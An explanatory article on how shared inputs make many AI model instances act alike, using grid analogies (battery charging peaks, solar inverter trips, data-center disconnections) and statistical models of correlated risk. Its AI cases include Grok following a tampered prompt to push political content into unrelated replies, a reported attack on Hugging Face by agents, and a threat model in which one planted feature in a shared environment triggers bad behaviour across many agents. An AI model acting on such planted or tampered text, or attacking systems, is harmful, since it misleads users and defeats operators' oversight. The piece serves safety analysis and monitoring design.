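# How shared inputs make AI instances with different contexts act alike

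## Instances, contexts and shared inputs

Companies that offer an AI model run many copies of it at once, each on a different conversation or task. Correlated behavior is the copies' tendency to do the same thing at about the same time. One cause is that they read some of the same things, such as a news headline, a share price, a safety notice or a line in the operator's instructions. A similar pattern occurs in electrical devices, such as solar inverters in separate buildings that disconnect together after a single fault on the grid.

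Home batteries are a simple case. Suppose ten thousand households buy electricity on the same tariff, with a cheap rate from 1 a.m. Their battery controllers all receive that tariff, apply the same rule and start charging in the same minute. Hirth (2026) models this effect in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*. If prices do not react to the batteries, the load on a local transformer in the cheapest hour equals the households' other consumption plus the number of batteries times their full rated power. At the 4 kilowatts per battery of Hirth's base case, ten thousand batteries add 40 megawatts across the grid.

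The effect shrinks when there are enough batteries to move the wholesale price, because charging in the cheapest hour then raises that hour's price and shifts some charging to other hours. Hirth reports that in simulations with this feedback, new peaks fall from nearly double the old peak to a few percent above it, or vanish. A rate fixed in advance lacks this feedback. One South Australian study, which *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) lists in a review table, put the peak of 1,000 electric cars at 3,688 kilowatts when timers started charging at the beginning of the off-peak period, compared with 871 kilowatts when cars charged on arrival under a flat tariff.

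A battery controller responds to a price and little else, whereas each copy of an AI model has pages of text that no other copy has. Among ten thousand copies, one is checking a tenancy agreement, another is looking for a bug in a payroll program, and another is helping a child with fractions. These differences make varied actions likely, but the copies may still act alike, depending on how many of them read the same text and how much it influences them compared with the rest of their context.

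### Models, instances and contexts

A large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model is a network design and its weights (numbers set by training), both of which stay fixed as the text grows. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) defines an instance as the model combined with the particular text it is given.

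An "instance" here means one running copy of a model working on one conversation or task, wherever the computing happens. It is not tied to a particular machine. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that one chip can serve many conversations in parallel, and that a single conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas between replies.

The context is everything an instance can read when it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation, documents and tool results. A large language model (LLM) generates text, and tools let it act. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as a web search or an order for a product. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An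 agent's context therefore grows as it works, and much of the new text comes from sources that other agents can also access.

A different context normally gives a different output because the whole context enters the calculation. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links between the 101st token and the hundred tokens before it in Llama 3 70B, a model they put at less than a twentieth of the size of the leading systems. The prediction at the 101st token draws on all of these links, so changing the earlier tokens changes the probabilities for the next one.

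Random sampling also makes instances differ. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning was in the context, so instances that started with identical text had already diverged before they were asked for an answer. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes a way to build populations of small models, also attributes differences between identical copies to random sampling and different inputs.

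Private context is the part of an instance's context that other instances do not have, such as a user's messages and files or the instance's own reasoning. A shared input is a text, number or event that enters the contexts of many instances within a short time.

Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and runs as a reply bot on the social network X, showed this effect in May 2025. For a few hours it brought up attacks on white farmers in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Cheddar mentions exchanges about video games and about a streaming service's return to the name HBO. According to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI added that the change had bypassed its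 review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then turned to South Africa, so the reply reflected both the podcast's question and the instruction shared across conversations.

### Same weights, same input, or messages

Instances can also act alike without any shared input, because copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same habits and blind spots. *Cognitive Cells* compares them to voltmeters of one factory model, where averaging many readings cancels the noise but keeps the calibration error that they all have. Models from different developers share some of these habits and blind spots, presumably because their training data overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on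 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a human overseer may see several agents agree and take it for confirmation when they have all made the same mistake.

Agents can also come to act alike through messages, when one makes an error or picks up an odd idea and writes it down for a second agent, which passes it on. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates agents that respond "synchronously to common information" from agents that pass errors through a network. Messages take time to travel, while a shared input can reach every instance directly. Cutting the links between agents stops the messages but does nothing about a web page that all of them read.

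Shared inputs are hard to study in isolation because instances that read the same text usually also have the same weights. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) varied only the input. They made four separate calls to one model, with no communication between them. In each call, the model had to choose whether to participate in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. The prompt also contained an identifier, a random string of 32 digits and letters unrelated to the task.

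Two of the models, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, used the identifier anyway. They tended to treat it as a number and to participate when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each of the four calls had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as if every member had chosen independently. When all four had the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, against 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. These groups did worse than if no one had ever participated. The average rate of participation stayed the same, so looking at one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem.

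The instances had the same weights and exchanged no messages in either arrangement, so one line of text made the difference. The shared input has to be something the model acts on, because identical prompts alone were not enough. With the identifier line removed, GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance.

When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own identifier and a shared one for the record in question, the agents used their own, so those in each group acted almost independently. But identifiers that look private can still have a shared part. Some begin with the time of their creation, so four different identifiers created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Those digits put all four in the lowest third of the range, and participation rose to about 94%. The task is artificial, and an arbitrary string is an odd basis for a decision.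 The experiment shows that a shared input can be enough to make agents act together, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, where the private context is longer and more relevant to the task.

### From a shared input to a joint action

Four steps lie between a shared input and an effect that anyone would notice: exposure, uptake, action and timing. A product recall can illustrate them. In spring 2026 Bayer recalled a 6-milliliter travel bottle of Afrin nasal spray because the packaging was not child-resistant. ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer product safety recall roundup for May 1, 2026* (2026) gives the number sold as about 786,100 and says that buyers can request a refund through a web form. Imagine ten thousand instances of a shopping assistant at work in the days after the notice appeared. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

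Exposure is the share of instances whose context contains the shared input. Most shopping conversations have nothing to do with nasal spray, so the notice never comes up in them. If 300 of 10,000 instances are helping someone with a cold, and 200 of those 300 run a search that returns the notice, exposure is 2%. A shop that pastes the notice into its assistant's instructions raises exposure to 100%, though the notice is irrelevant to most of its conversations.

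Uptake is the probability that an exposed instance acts as the shared input suggests. If uptake is 80%, then 160 of the 200 exposed instances act. Sometimes an instance's private context gives it good reason not to act on the notice. The recall covers one size and seven lot numbers, so a customer who holds a larger bottle needs no refund. The wording of a notice probably also affects uptake. Entries on the official list of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC (2026), state the hazard and then give the remedy as an instruction, such as that owners of one high chair "should stop using the high chairs immediately". Uptake may be lower when the context is long. Anthropic describes a model's attention as a limited budget and notes that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, so a notice deep in a long task could have less effect than the same notice in a short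 chat.

The instances can still act differently. One adds a sentence of warning to its reply, while another, with permission to use tools, takes the bottle out of the customer's basket or fills in the refund form. The warnings from 160 instances go to 160 different people and don't combine, but 160 refund requests add up because they all arrive at the same form.

Whether similar actions by many instances add up to a burden depends on their timing. Bayer publishes a recall notice once, but a shopping assistant looks it up only when a customer happens to ask, so the requests may be spread over weeks. Agents that check a recall feed every ten minutes would all act within ten minutes of publication. Nearly all batteries on a common tariff receive the price and respond to it, and they do so at the same time of day. Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, has published a warning that smart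 chargers responding to time-of-use tariffs could cause a sudden step in demand of between 1.7 and 3.6 gigawatts. British law, in *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, requires car chargers by default to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds. This changes only the timing, since every charger still receives the price and responds to it. According to the document NESO published, demand could ramp up by several gigawatts even with the delay.

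### Failures that start in a common environment

The recall is harmless, but the same four steps could spread a harmful text. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems), Anderson describes two ways many agents could go wrong together. In what he calls agent-agent spread, harmful ideas or behaviors pass from one agent to another. In environment-agent spread, agents that share an environment, such as a very common website or the single code repository used by a whole AI laboratory, all encounter the same feature, which triggers bad behavior in each of them. He writes that failures "could correlate across all of them", so that one event would do far more damage than people expect.

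This claim rests on argument, not measurement. The incidents Anderson discusses, chiefly the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, mostly involve agents that communicated or divided up work. They support the first kind of spread much better than the second, for which he gives no example. He also concedes in a footnote that such failures could have many explanations, each implying a different amount of correlation across instances and across models. The Grok episode comes closer to the second kind, but there the text was in the operator's own instructions, which developers train models to follow. A comment in a code file lacks that authority, so far fewer instances might act on it. Anderson advises monitoring a group of agents with a different model from the one that runs them, ideally one from another family. This still seems sound, because a monitor with the same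 weights might fail on the same text.

It is sometimes right for instances to act alike. If a recall is genuine, every assistant that talks to a buyer of the product should give the same warning. Ezaki and colleagues mention a case from software engineering in which several services handle one request and use a shared random number so that either all of them record it or none do. A shared input does harm when it is false, or when the action it prompts is wrong for the person concerned. A less obvious problem arises with the batteries, because each is right to charge in the cheapest hour but the transformer has to carry their combined load.

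## How one grid disturbance trips many inverters

Batteries that start charging together respond to one price, which reaches all of them unchanged. Solar inverters can also act together, although each measures only the electricity at its own terminals. An inverter converts direct current from solar panels or batteries into the grid's alternating current. In August 2016, a short circuit on one power line in Southern California led solar plants over a wide area to cut nearly 1,200 megawatts of output, though all of them still had a working connection to the grid.

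### What an inverter measures

The voltage on a grid rises and falls in a regular wave, 60 times a second in North America and 50 in Europe. An inverter has to feed in its current in step with that wave, so it continually samples the voltage and computes the wave's frequency (the number of waves per second) and size. Engineers express the size as a fraction of its normal value, or "per unit", so a voltage of 0.9 per unit is 10% below normal.

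Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid. It falls when power plants supply less than customers use, and it rises when they supply more. Voltage varies much more from place to place. A short circuit on a line, which engineers call a fault, lowers voltage sharply nearby and less farther away. Automatic switches normally disconnect the damaged line within a few hundredths of a second, and the voltage elsewhere recovers.

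An inverter's protection settings combine a limit with a length of time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids, published such limits and times in its standard PRC-024-2. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) reproduces the values for the western grid. A generator had to stay connected for three minutes if frequency fell just below 59.4 hertz, and for three-quarters of a second if it fell just below 57.3 hertz. At 57 hertz it could disconnect at once.

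An inverter can respond to a disturbance in one of three ways. It can ride through, which means it keeps feeding current to the grid. It can enter momentary cessation, in which it stops feeding current but stays connected, then resumes soon after the voltage returns to the permitted range. Or it can trip, in which case it shuts off and typically waits about five minutes before restarting. Some manufacturers also used "ride through" for momentary cessation because the inverter stays connected, but the two affect the grid very differently, since an inverter in momentary cessation supplies no power.

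### The Blue Cut fire

The Blue Cut fire started in California's Cajon Pass at 10:36 a.m. on August 16, 2016, and moved toward a corridor with five high-voltage lines. It caused 15 faults that day. The lines' protection cleared all of them normally, and only four led to a loss of solar output. The largest loss, 1,178 megawatts, came at 11:45 a.m., when two of the three conductors of a 500-kilovolt line short-circuited for about 42 milliseconds.

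Inverters that tripped on low frequency accounted for about 700 megawatts of the lost output. They had computed a frequency below 57 hertz, but the grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, and the lost output itself caused that dip.

The error came from the way an inverter works out frequency. A control circuit called a phase-locked loop tracks the timing of the voltage wave, and a fault between two conductors makes that timing jump. Suppose the wave slips back by 18 degrees, a twentieth of a full cycle. An inverter that measures over one cycle, or a sixtieth of a second, finds the wave 0.05 cycles short. Dividing 0.05 by a sixtieth of a second gives an error of 3 hertz, so the computed frequency drops from 60 to 57 although no generator has slowed down. Averaged over a full second, the same jump would change the result by only 0.05 hertz. (The 18 degrees are an illustration,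 not a measurement from the fire.)

The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or below, which left no time for the wave to settle. Manufacturers later played recordings of the fault into their inverters. One inverter model computed a frequency far below the real one and very close to the trip setting.

Another 450 megawatts or so went into momentary cessation because the local voltage fell below 0.9 per unit, then returned gradually over about two minutes. Roughly 100 megawatts tripped on excess direct current after the inverters had begun momentary cessation, and the manufacturers had not found the cause when NERC published its report. These figures are rounded, so they sum to slightly more than the total. About two-thirds of the lost output was back within five minutes, but three plants kept 400 megawatts off until the next day, reportedly on the grid operator's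 orders.

NERC's presentation *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) traces the frequency trips, the largest part of the loss, to a single manufacturer's inverters. The investigators had collected data from 26 solar developments with inverters from 10 manufacturers. The inverters that tripped on frequency followed the table in PRC-024-2, which listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz. NERC meant that a generator may trip at that frequency if its equipment needs protection, but many manufacturers thought it must. Since only one manufacturer's inverters tripped on frequency, how those inverters computed frequency presumably mattered as well as the rule.

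Momentary cessation was more widespread. Most installed inverters stopped feeding current whenever voltage fell below 0.9 or rose above 1.1 per unit. Certification probably helped make different brands behave alike. The US electrical code required solar developers to install certified inverters, and the certification tests drew on a standard for generators of less than 10 megawatts on local networks. That standard favored quick disconnection, partly to keep cut-off sections of the network from staying live. Manufacturers then used the standard as the default for large plants on the main grid, where quick disconnection could do more harm.

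### Different voltages, one threshold

The plants that stopped on low voltage didn't all measure the same voltage. In an invented example, a plant near the fault reads 0.55 per unit and one much farther away reads 0.85. Both stop because both readings are below the 0.9 threshold. Different readings therefore lead to the same action, and the share of plants that stop is the share whose local voltage falls below the threshold. This makes the grid a useful comparison for AI instances, which can also act alike even though their contexts differ.

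NERC's investigators simulated a severe fault at a substation on the affected transmission system, with all the large solar plants in the study area set to the same voltage threshold. At a threshold of 0.75 per unit, 5,421 megawatts went into momentary cessation. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for the same fault increased that to 7,198 megawatts, because it brought in plants where the voltage dip was milder. In separate simulations by the utility Southern California Edison, a threshold of 0.5 affected very few inverters.

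These runs were deliberately worst-case, because real plants have a mixture of settings, but they help explain why a single fault can affect so much solar output. Developers also tend to build large solar plants close together, where there is plenty of sun, available land and a transmission line, so a fault often lowers the voltage at many of them at once.

A shared disturbance doesn't always have a large effect. The 15 faults on the day of the Blue Cut fire were roughly the same size and duration, yet the solar losses ranged from nothing to 1,178 megawatts. One likely reason is the type of fault, since a fault between two conductors produces a larger jump in timing than a fault between one conductor and the ground. Another is that the 400 megawatts were already off, so the afternoon faults could not trip them again. The utility and the grid operator found eleven similar cases between August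 2016 and May 2017, including the four from that day. The smallest loss was 30 megawatts.

A limit on frequency can be more dangerous than one on voltage, because every inverter on the grid measures nearly the same frequency. Germany's "50.2 hertz problem" arose from connection rules that required small solar systems to disconnect immediately if frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, slightly above Europe's normal 50. The rule was harmless when there was little solar power, since a high frequency means the grid has too much generation. But by about 2011, Germany had many gigawatts of solar capacity with this setting, and the fast reserve for the whole continental grid was only about 3 gigawatts. On a sunny day, a modest surplus of generation could have triggered a shutdown far larger than the reserve could cover.

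Here the standard itself had created the shared threshold. Germany changed the rule so that new inverters reduce their output gradually as frequency rises above 50.2 hertz. A 2012 ordinance also required several hundred thousand older systems to be retrofitted. Many of these received different cut-off frequencies, so that a rising frequency would switch off only some of them.

### A second fire and a different trigger

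After the Blue Cut fire, the manufacturer of the inverters that had tripped on frequency added a five-second delay before such trips. NERC issued an alert to plant owners, whose replies showed that more than 6,200 megawatts of solar capacity, 37% of the total they reported, was vulnerable to the same error. By October 9, 2017, the manufacturer had changed the setting on over 97% of its inverters on the main grid in the California operator's area, according to the *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) by NERC and WECC, the regional reliability body for the West.

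That day the Canyon 2 fire caused two faults near Anaheim Hills, a little over two minutes apart. Solar output fell by 682 megawatts after the first and by 937 megawatts after the second. No inverter tripped on frequency, so the correction had worked. Very brief voltage spikes caused most of the trips.

In one recording, the voltage stayed above 1.2 times its normal peak for 1.3 milliseconds, less than a tenth of a cycle. PRC-024-2 allowed an immediate trip at 1.2 per unit, but that limit applied to a value calculated over the whole wave. Some inverters compared individual samples with it instead, so a spike too short to count under the intended measure was enough to shut them off. Many owners had also mistaken the edge of the voltage range in which a generator must stay connected for the point where it must trip, the same misunderstanding as with frequency the year before.

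Momentary cessation may have caused some of the spikes. Many of the affected plants have capacitors, which help keep voltage up while the inverters are running. During a fault, the inverters stop feeding current but the capacitors stay connected, so the voltage inside the plant may overshoot when the fault clears, before the inverters resume. NERC and WECC offer this as a possibility that needs detailed simulation. If it is right, one protective response triggered another inside the same plant.

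Output also returned more slowly than it should have. Some plants have a central controller that limits how fast total output can rise. That limit is sensible in normal operation, but after the fault it held back inverters that were ready to resume at once. One manufacturer's inverters tripped on reverse current and needed a manual reset, which kept them off for 81 minutes on average.

### Delays, wider limits and faster recovery

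With a delay before tripping, an inverter disconnects only if an abnormal reading persists. At Blue Cut the distorted wave lasted a few hundredths of a second, so a five-second delay would have prevented the frequency trips. An inverter with this delay still disconnects if the frequency really stays too low. Filtering the voltage measurement can similarly prevent trips caused by brief spikes. The random delay in British car chargers, by contrast, only spreads the same actions over ten minutes.

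Wider limits reduce the number of inverters that respond. NERC wants owners to set protection according to what their equipment can withstand, and to treat the limits in the standard as a minimum. But at least one manufacturer told the investigators of the Blue Cut fire that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep feeding current when voltage fell below 0.9 per unit. Some inverters came from companies that no longer existed.

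If inverters have to stop, restoring their output faster limits the drop in grid frequency. In NERC's simulations with the 0.9 limit, inverters supplying about 7,200 megawatts stopped feeding current. When they all tripped and stayed off, frequency fell to around 59.37 hertz, low enough for automatic systems to start cutting off customers. When they returned to full output within a second of the voltage recovering, frequency fell only to about 59.84 hertz.

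In 2017 NERC recommended that an inverter's output return to its earlier level within five seconds. Later studies found that recovery times longer than half a second could cause stability problems over a wide area, so in 2018 NERC and WECC shortened the recommended time to half a second. They also advised against any use of momentary cessation in new plants.

### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

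On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after generators disconnected because of high voltage. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that both countries lost their entire load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 megawatts in Portugal. Inverters and common settings contributed, but the event unfolded differently from the California fires.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes three main losses of generation. At 12:32:57 p.m., 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and about a second after that, another 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces. The plants had been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves energy back and forth without delivering it. Each disconnection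 therefore raised the voltage for the remaining plants and brought more of them to their limits.

The losses in Spain were a cascade, in which each trip helped cause the next, whereas in California a single fault reached many plants almost at once. The first large loss in Spain came from one transformer, which cut off the generation behind it. No fault in California cut off a solar plant.

The voltage limits still mattered because, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains, they left little or no room between permitted operation and disconnection. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some plants had set their limits lower than the rules allowed, and some tripped without delay.

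Rooftop solar systems also disconnected. According to Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, small systems were sensitive to high voltage even when transmission-grid voltage was acceptable. A household inverter measures the voltage on its own street, so an operator who watches only the transmission grid can miss when many small inverters reach their limits.

ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control and rapid changes in output, so protection settings alone do not explain it. The panel's recommendations include checking generators' protection settings and requiring small solar systems to ride through periods of high voltage.

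### Data centers that left the grid together

Large users of electricity can disconnect together too. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused a new fault. The faults made the voltage dip six times in 82 seconds, and data centers in the area disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

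Most of the data centers did not respond to the first voltage dip. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that many data centers counted dips and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected then and stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect the data centers by hand.

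Some of the backup systems rely on batteries and normally return to the grid within moments, while others use a flywheel and a diesel engine and usually need a manual transfer. The counting rule could work with either design, so buildings with different backup systems responded the same way. Neither the rule nor the line's repeated attempts to reconnect would have caused such a large loss alone.

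As data centers have grown rapidly, the losses have become larger. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other eastern states, reported a drop in demand of about 3,800 megawatts on July 22, 2026, the largest of its kind on its system. After a fault, a first group of data centers with 2,970 megawatts of demand disconnected. The lost demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group with 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (These preliminary figures add up to a little more than PJM's total.) The event began like Blue Cut, with one fault that reached many sites, and continued like the Spanish cascade on a smaller scale. Operators brought the balance between supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

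NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026) announced a review of drops in demand at cryptocurrency-mining sites. Like the drops at data centers, these followed faults that the grid had cleared normally.

North American rules for generators are further along than those for large electricity users. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for inverter-based plants in 2019. In July 2025 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved PRC-029-1, a mandatory ride-through standard for solar, wind and battery plants on the main grid. Data centers and other computing sites have no equivalent yet. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) concludes that NERC must act now on the risks they pose, and on July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. Those standards will not include minimum requirements for riding through changes in voltage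 or frequency. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

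## The mathematics of a shared input

Ten thousand instances that act independently are easy to predict as a group. If each has a 1% chance of acting in a given hour, about 100 of them act, and the number usually stays between 80 and 120. A shared input can make that range much wider, even if it barely changes how often any two instances act together. Statisticians, ecologists and bankers worked out most of the theory for voters, wild animals and loans, long before anyone ran large numbers of language models.

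### Pairwise correlation and the variance floor

Pairwise correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far two instances' actions vary together. In each period, each instance's action differs from its own average by some amount. The correlation is the average product of the two instances' differences over many periods, divided by the variance σ², which is the average squared difference for one instance. It is 1 if the two always move together, 0 if they act independently, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions.

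Many acts either happen or don't, such as filing a refund request. If an act counts as 1 and its absence as 0, an instance that acts with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), and the correlation is

ρ = (P(both act) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose p is 1% and ρ is 0.01. Two independent instances would both act in one period out of 10,000. With this correlation, they would both act in about two, a difference that hardly anyone watching a single pair would notice.

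In a large group, these small links add up because there are so many pairs. The variance of the sum of N actions consists of N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, one for every ordered pair, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks toward zero as N grows. The second term, the variance floor, doesn't contain N, so it stays the same however many instances join. In the example with 10,000 instances, the average number of acts is still 100, but the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) rises from about 10 to about 100.

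One can also ask how many independent instances would give an average with the same variance. This effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 instances and a correlation ρ of 0.01, the effective number of independent instances is about 99. A million instances would raise it only to just under 100, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits the underlying result to work on voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992, and applies it to repeated samples from one language model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit on the independent evidence that a panel of language models judging answers can provide, however many judges are added, if their errors are positively correlated.

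*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) models each agent's error as the sum of a part common to all agents and a private part, so ρ is the common part's share of the error's variance. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that 99% of the variation in one instance's behavior is private. In a group of 10,000, the private variation almost cancels out, and the common 1% accounts for nearly all the variation in the group's total.

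The formulas assume that all instances have the same variance, but correlations may differ between pairs if ρ is the average. A more serious limitation is that the formulas describe only variance. A group whose activity varies moderately every hour can have the same variance as one whose activity is steady for days and then surges.

### A burst in one period out of a hundred

Suppose again that each of 10,000 instances normally acts with a probability of 1%. In one period out of a hundred, on average, a shared input appears. Each instance then has a 30% chance of having it in its context, and an exposed instance acts with a probability of 50%. (All these figures are invented.)

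When the input appears, it reaches about 3,000 instances, and about 1,500 of them act. About 70 of the other 7,000 also act, as they would have anyway. In total, about 1,570 instances act, instead of the 100 that would have acted without the input.

The spread around that total is small. Before anyone knows which instances the input has reached, each has the same chance of acting, 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 15.7%. The instances still decide independently, so the variance of the total is 10,000 × 0.157 × 0.843, or about 1,324, and the standard deviation is about 36. In about 95% of such periods, between 1,500 and 1,640 instances act.

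Private contexts determine which instances are among the 1,570. One shopping assistant never looks up the recall, and another finds that its customer has a different bottle. Across thousands of instances these differences average out, so the size of the burst is predictable, but still large. It would be smaller if fewer instances were exposed or fewer of those exposed acted. If only 5% of exposed instances acted, the total would be about 220.

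The correlation over all periods shows little of this. An instance's overall probability of acting is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 15.7%, or 1.147%. The probability that two particular instances both act is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.157², or about 0.0345%. With these values, the formula for ρ gives about 0.019.

That correlation corresponds to an effective number of about 53 independent instances, which gives the right variance but greatly underestimates the chance of a burst. If 53 independent instances acted at the same average rate, 15% or more of them would act together in fewer than one period in a million. In the example, a burst that large occurs in about one period in a hundred.

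A test may miss the burst. The correlation is exactly zero in the 99% of periods without the shared input, and a test that covers 100 periods has a 37% chance of including no burst. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* describes a similar effect with test questions. Separate samples from one model are independent on any given question, but they are correlated across questions because some questions are harder than others. In the same way, a shared input produces correlation across periods because some periods have the input and others don't.

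The calculation assumes that the input's reach and persuasiveness are both known, which may not hold in practice. If the input reached 10% of instances half the time and 50% the other half, the average burst would still be 1,570, but individual bursts would be close to either 590 or 2,550. The standard deviation of 36 includes only the scatter that private contexts cause, not uncertainty about how far a text spreads or how persuasive it is.

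The calculation also assumes that instances don't affect one another after the input is released. This assumption fails if they exchange messages, or if early actions change what later instances see. A refund form might stop working after the first thousand requests, or a share price might fall further as more agents sell.

### A threshold and a common factor

The shared input in the burst example is either present or absent, but many inputs vary in strength, as when a price falls by 1% or by 20%. Banks have a model for inputs like these, because a recession can be mild or severe and affects all their borrowers at once. In *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, Vasicek (2002) assumes that a borrower defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes, and that the value of those assets depends partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own circumstances.

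Applied to AI instances, the rule is that instance i acts if

√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ > t

Z is the strength of the shared input, εᵢ is the effect of the instance's private context, and t is the threshold. Z and all the εᵢ are independent random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the variance of the sum at 1, so t alone sets the average probability of acting. When t is 2.33, that probability is 1%.

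If ρ = 0.2 and the shared input is unusually strong, at Z = 3, the shared part contributes 0.447 × 3, or 1.34. An instance then acts if its private push exceeds (2.33 − 1.34) / 0.894, or about 1.1, and about 13.5% of instances do. At Z = 2, 5.4% of instances act, and at Z = 0, less than 0.5% do. Z is 3 or more in about one period out of 740.

A correlation of 0.2 is typical of lending to companies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets correlations between 0.12 and 0.24 for large companies, with lower values for riskier ones, and 0.15 for home mortgages. Supervisors based the company figures on records of actual defaults. For AI instances, 0.2 is only an illustration, although *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies the same type of model to errors that different language models share.

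In this model, ρ is the correlation between the hidden pushes toward acting, and the correlation between the acts themselves is much lower. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) gives the formula for converting one into the other. If the average probability of acting is 1%, a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.024 between acts. Anyone comparing published figures therefore needs to know which of the two correlations each figure measures.

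The threshold model's correlation of 0.024 is close to the burst example's 0.019, and the average probability of acting is nearly the same in both. But 1,500 or more of 10,000 instances act together in about one period out of 100 in the burst example, and in fewer than one out of 1,000 in the threshold model.

Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, calculated how large such discrepancies can be. They considered 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a correlation of 0.0766 between any two defaults. Three kinds of model then in use at banks put the chance of 500 or more defaults between 0.04% and 0.11%. But with the same default probability and correlation, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 1.8%. If defaults are independent once the state of the economy is known, the maximum is 1.5%, reached when the economy has only two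 states, one ordinary and one very bad. The burst example also has this two-state form. Even an accurate average rate and correlation are therefore not enough to estimate the risk of a mass event.

The threshold model also describes the solar plants that stopped on low voltage. Z is the severity of the fault, εᵢ is the plant's position on the grid, and t is its protection limit. If t falls from 2.33 to 2.0, the share that acts at Z = 3 rises from 13.5% to about 23%, much as a more sensitive voltage limit caused plants farther from the fault to stop. An engineer can read and change the limit in an inverter's settings, but an AI instance has no such setting, so t only summarizes how often instances act in tests.

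A threshold also concentrates the correlation in extreme periods. Walter, Castorani and colleagues (2022), in *Tail‐dependent spatial synchrony arises from nonlinear driver–response relationships*, found this pattern in 33 years of satellite records of giant kelp at 361 sites along the California coast. Waves below a certain height do little damage to kelp. On sheltered coasts, where waves are usually below that height, the kelp declined together in years with relatively large waves. On exposed coasts, where waves are usually damaging, the kelp recovered together in calm years. AI instances that rarely come near the point of acting would show little correlation until an unusually strong input arrives, like the kelp at sheltered sites.

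Vasicek derived his formula for a very large number of loans with the same default probability and the same correlation, none large enough to dominate the total. The formula may not depend heavily on these conditions. In a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, with very unequal sizes and 14 common factors instead of one, it still fitted the largest losses reasonably well.

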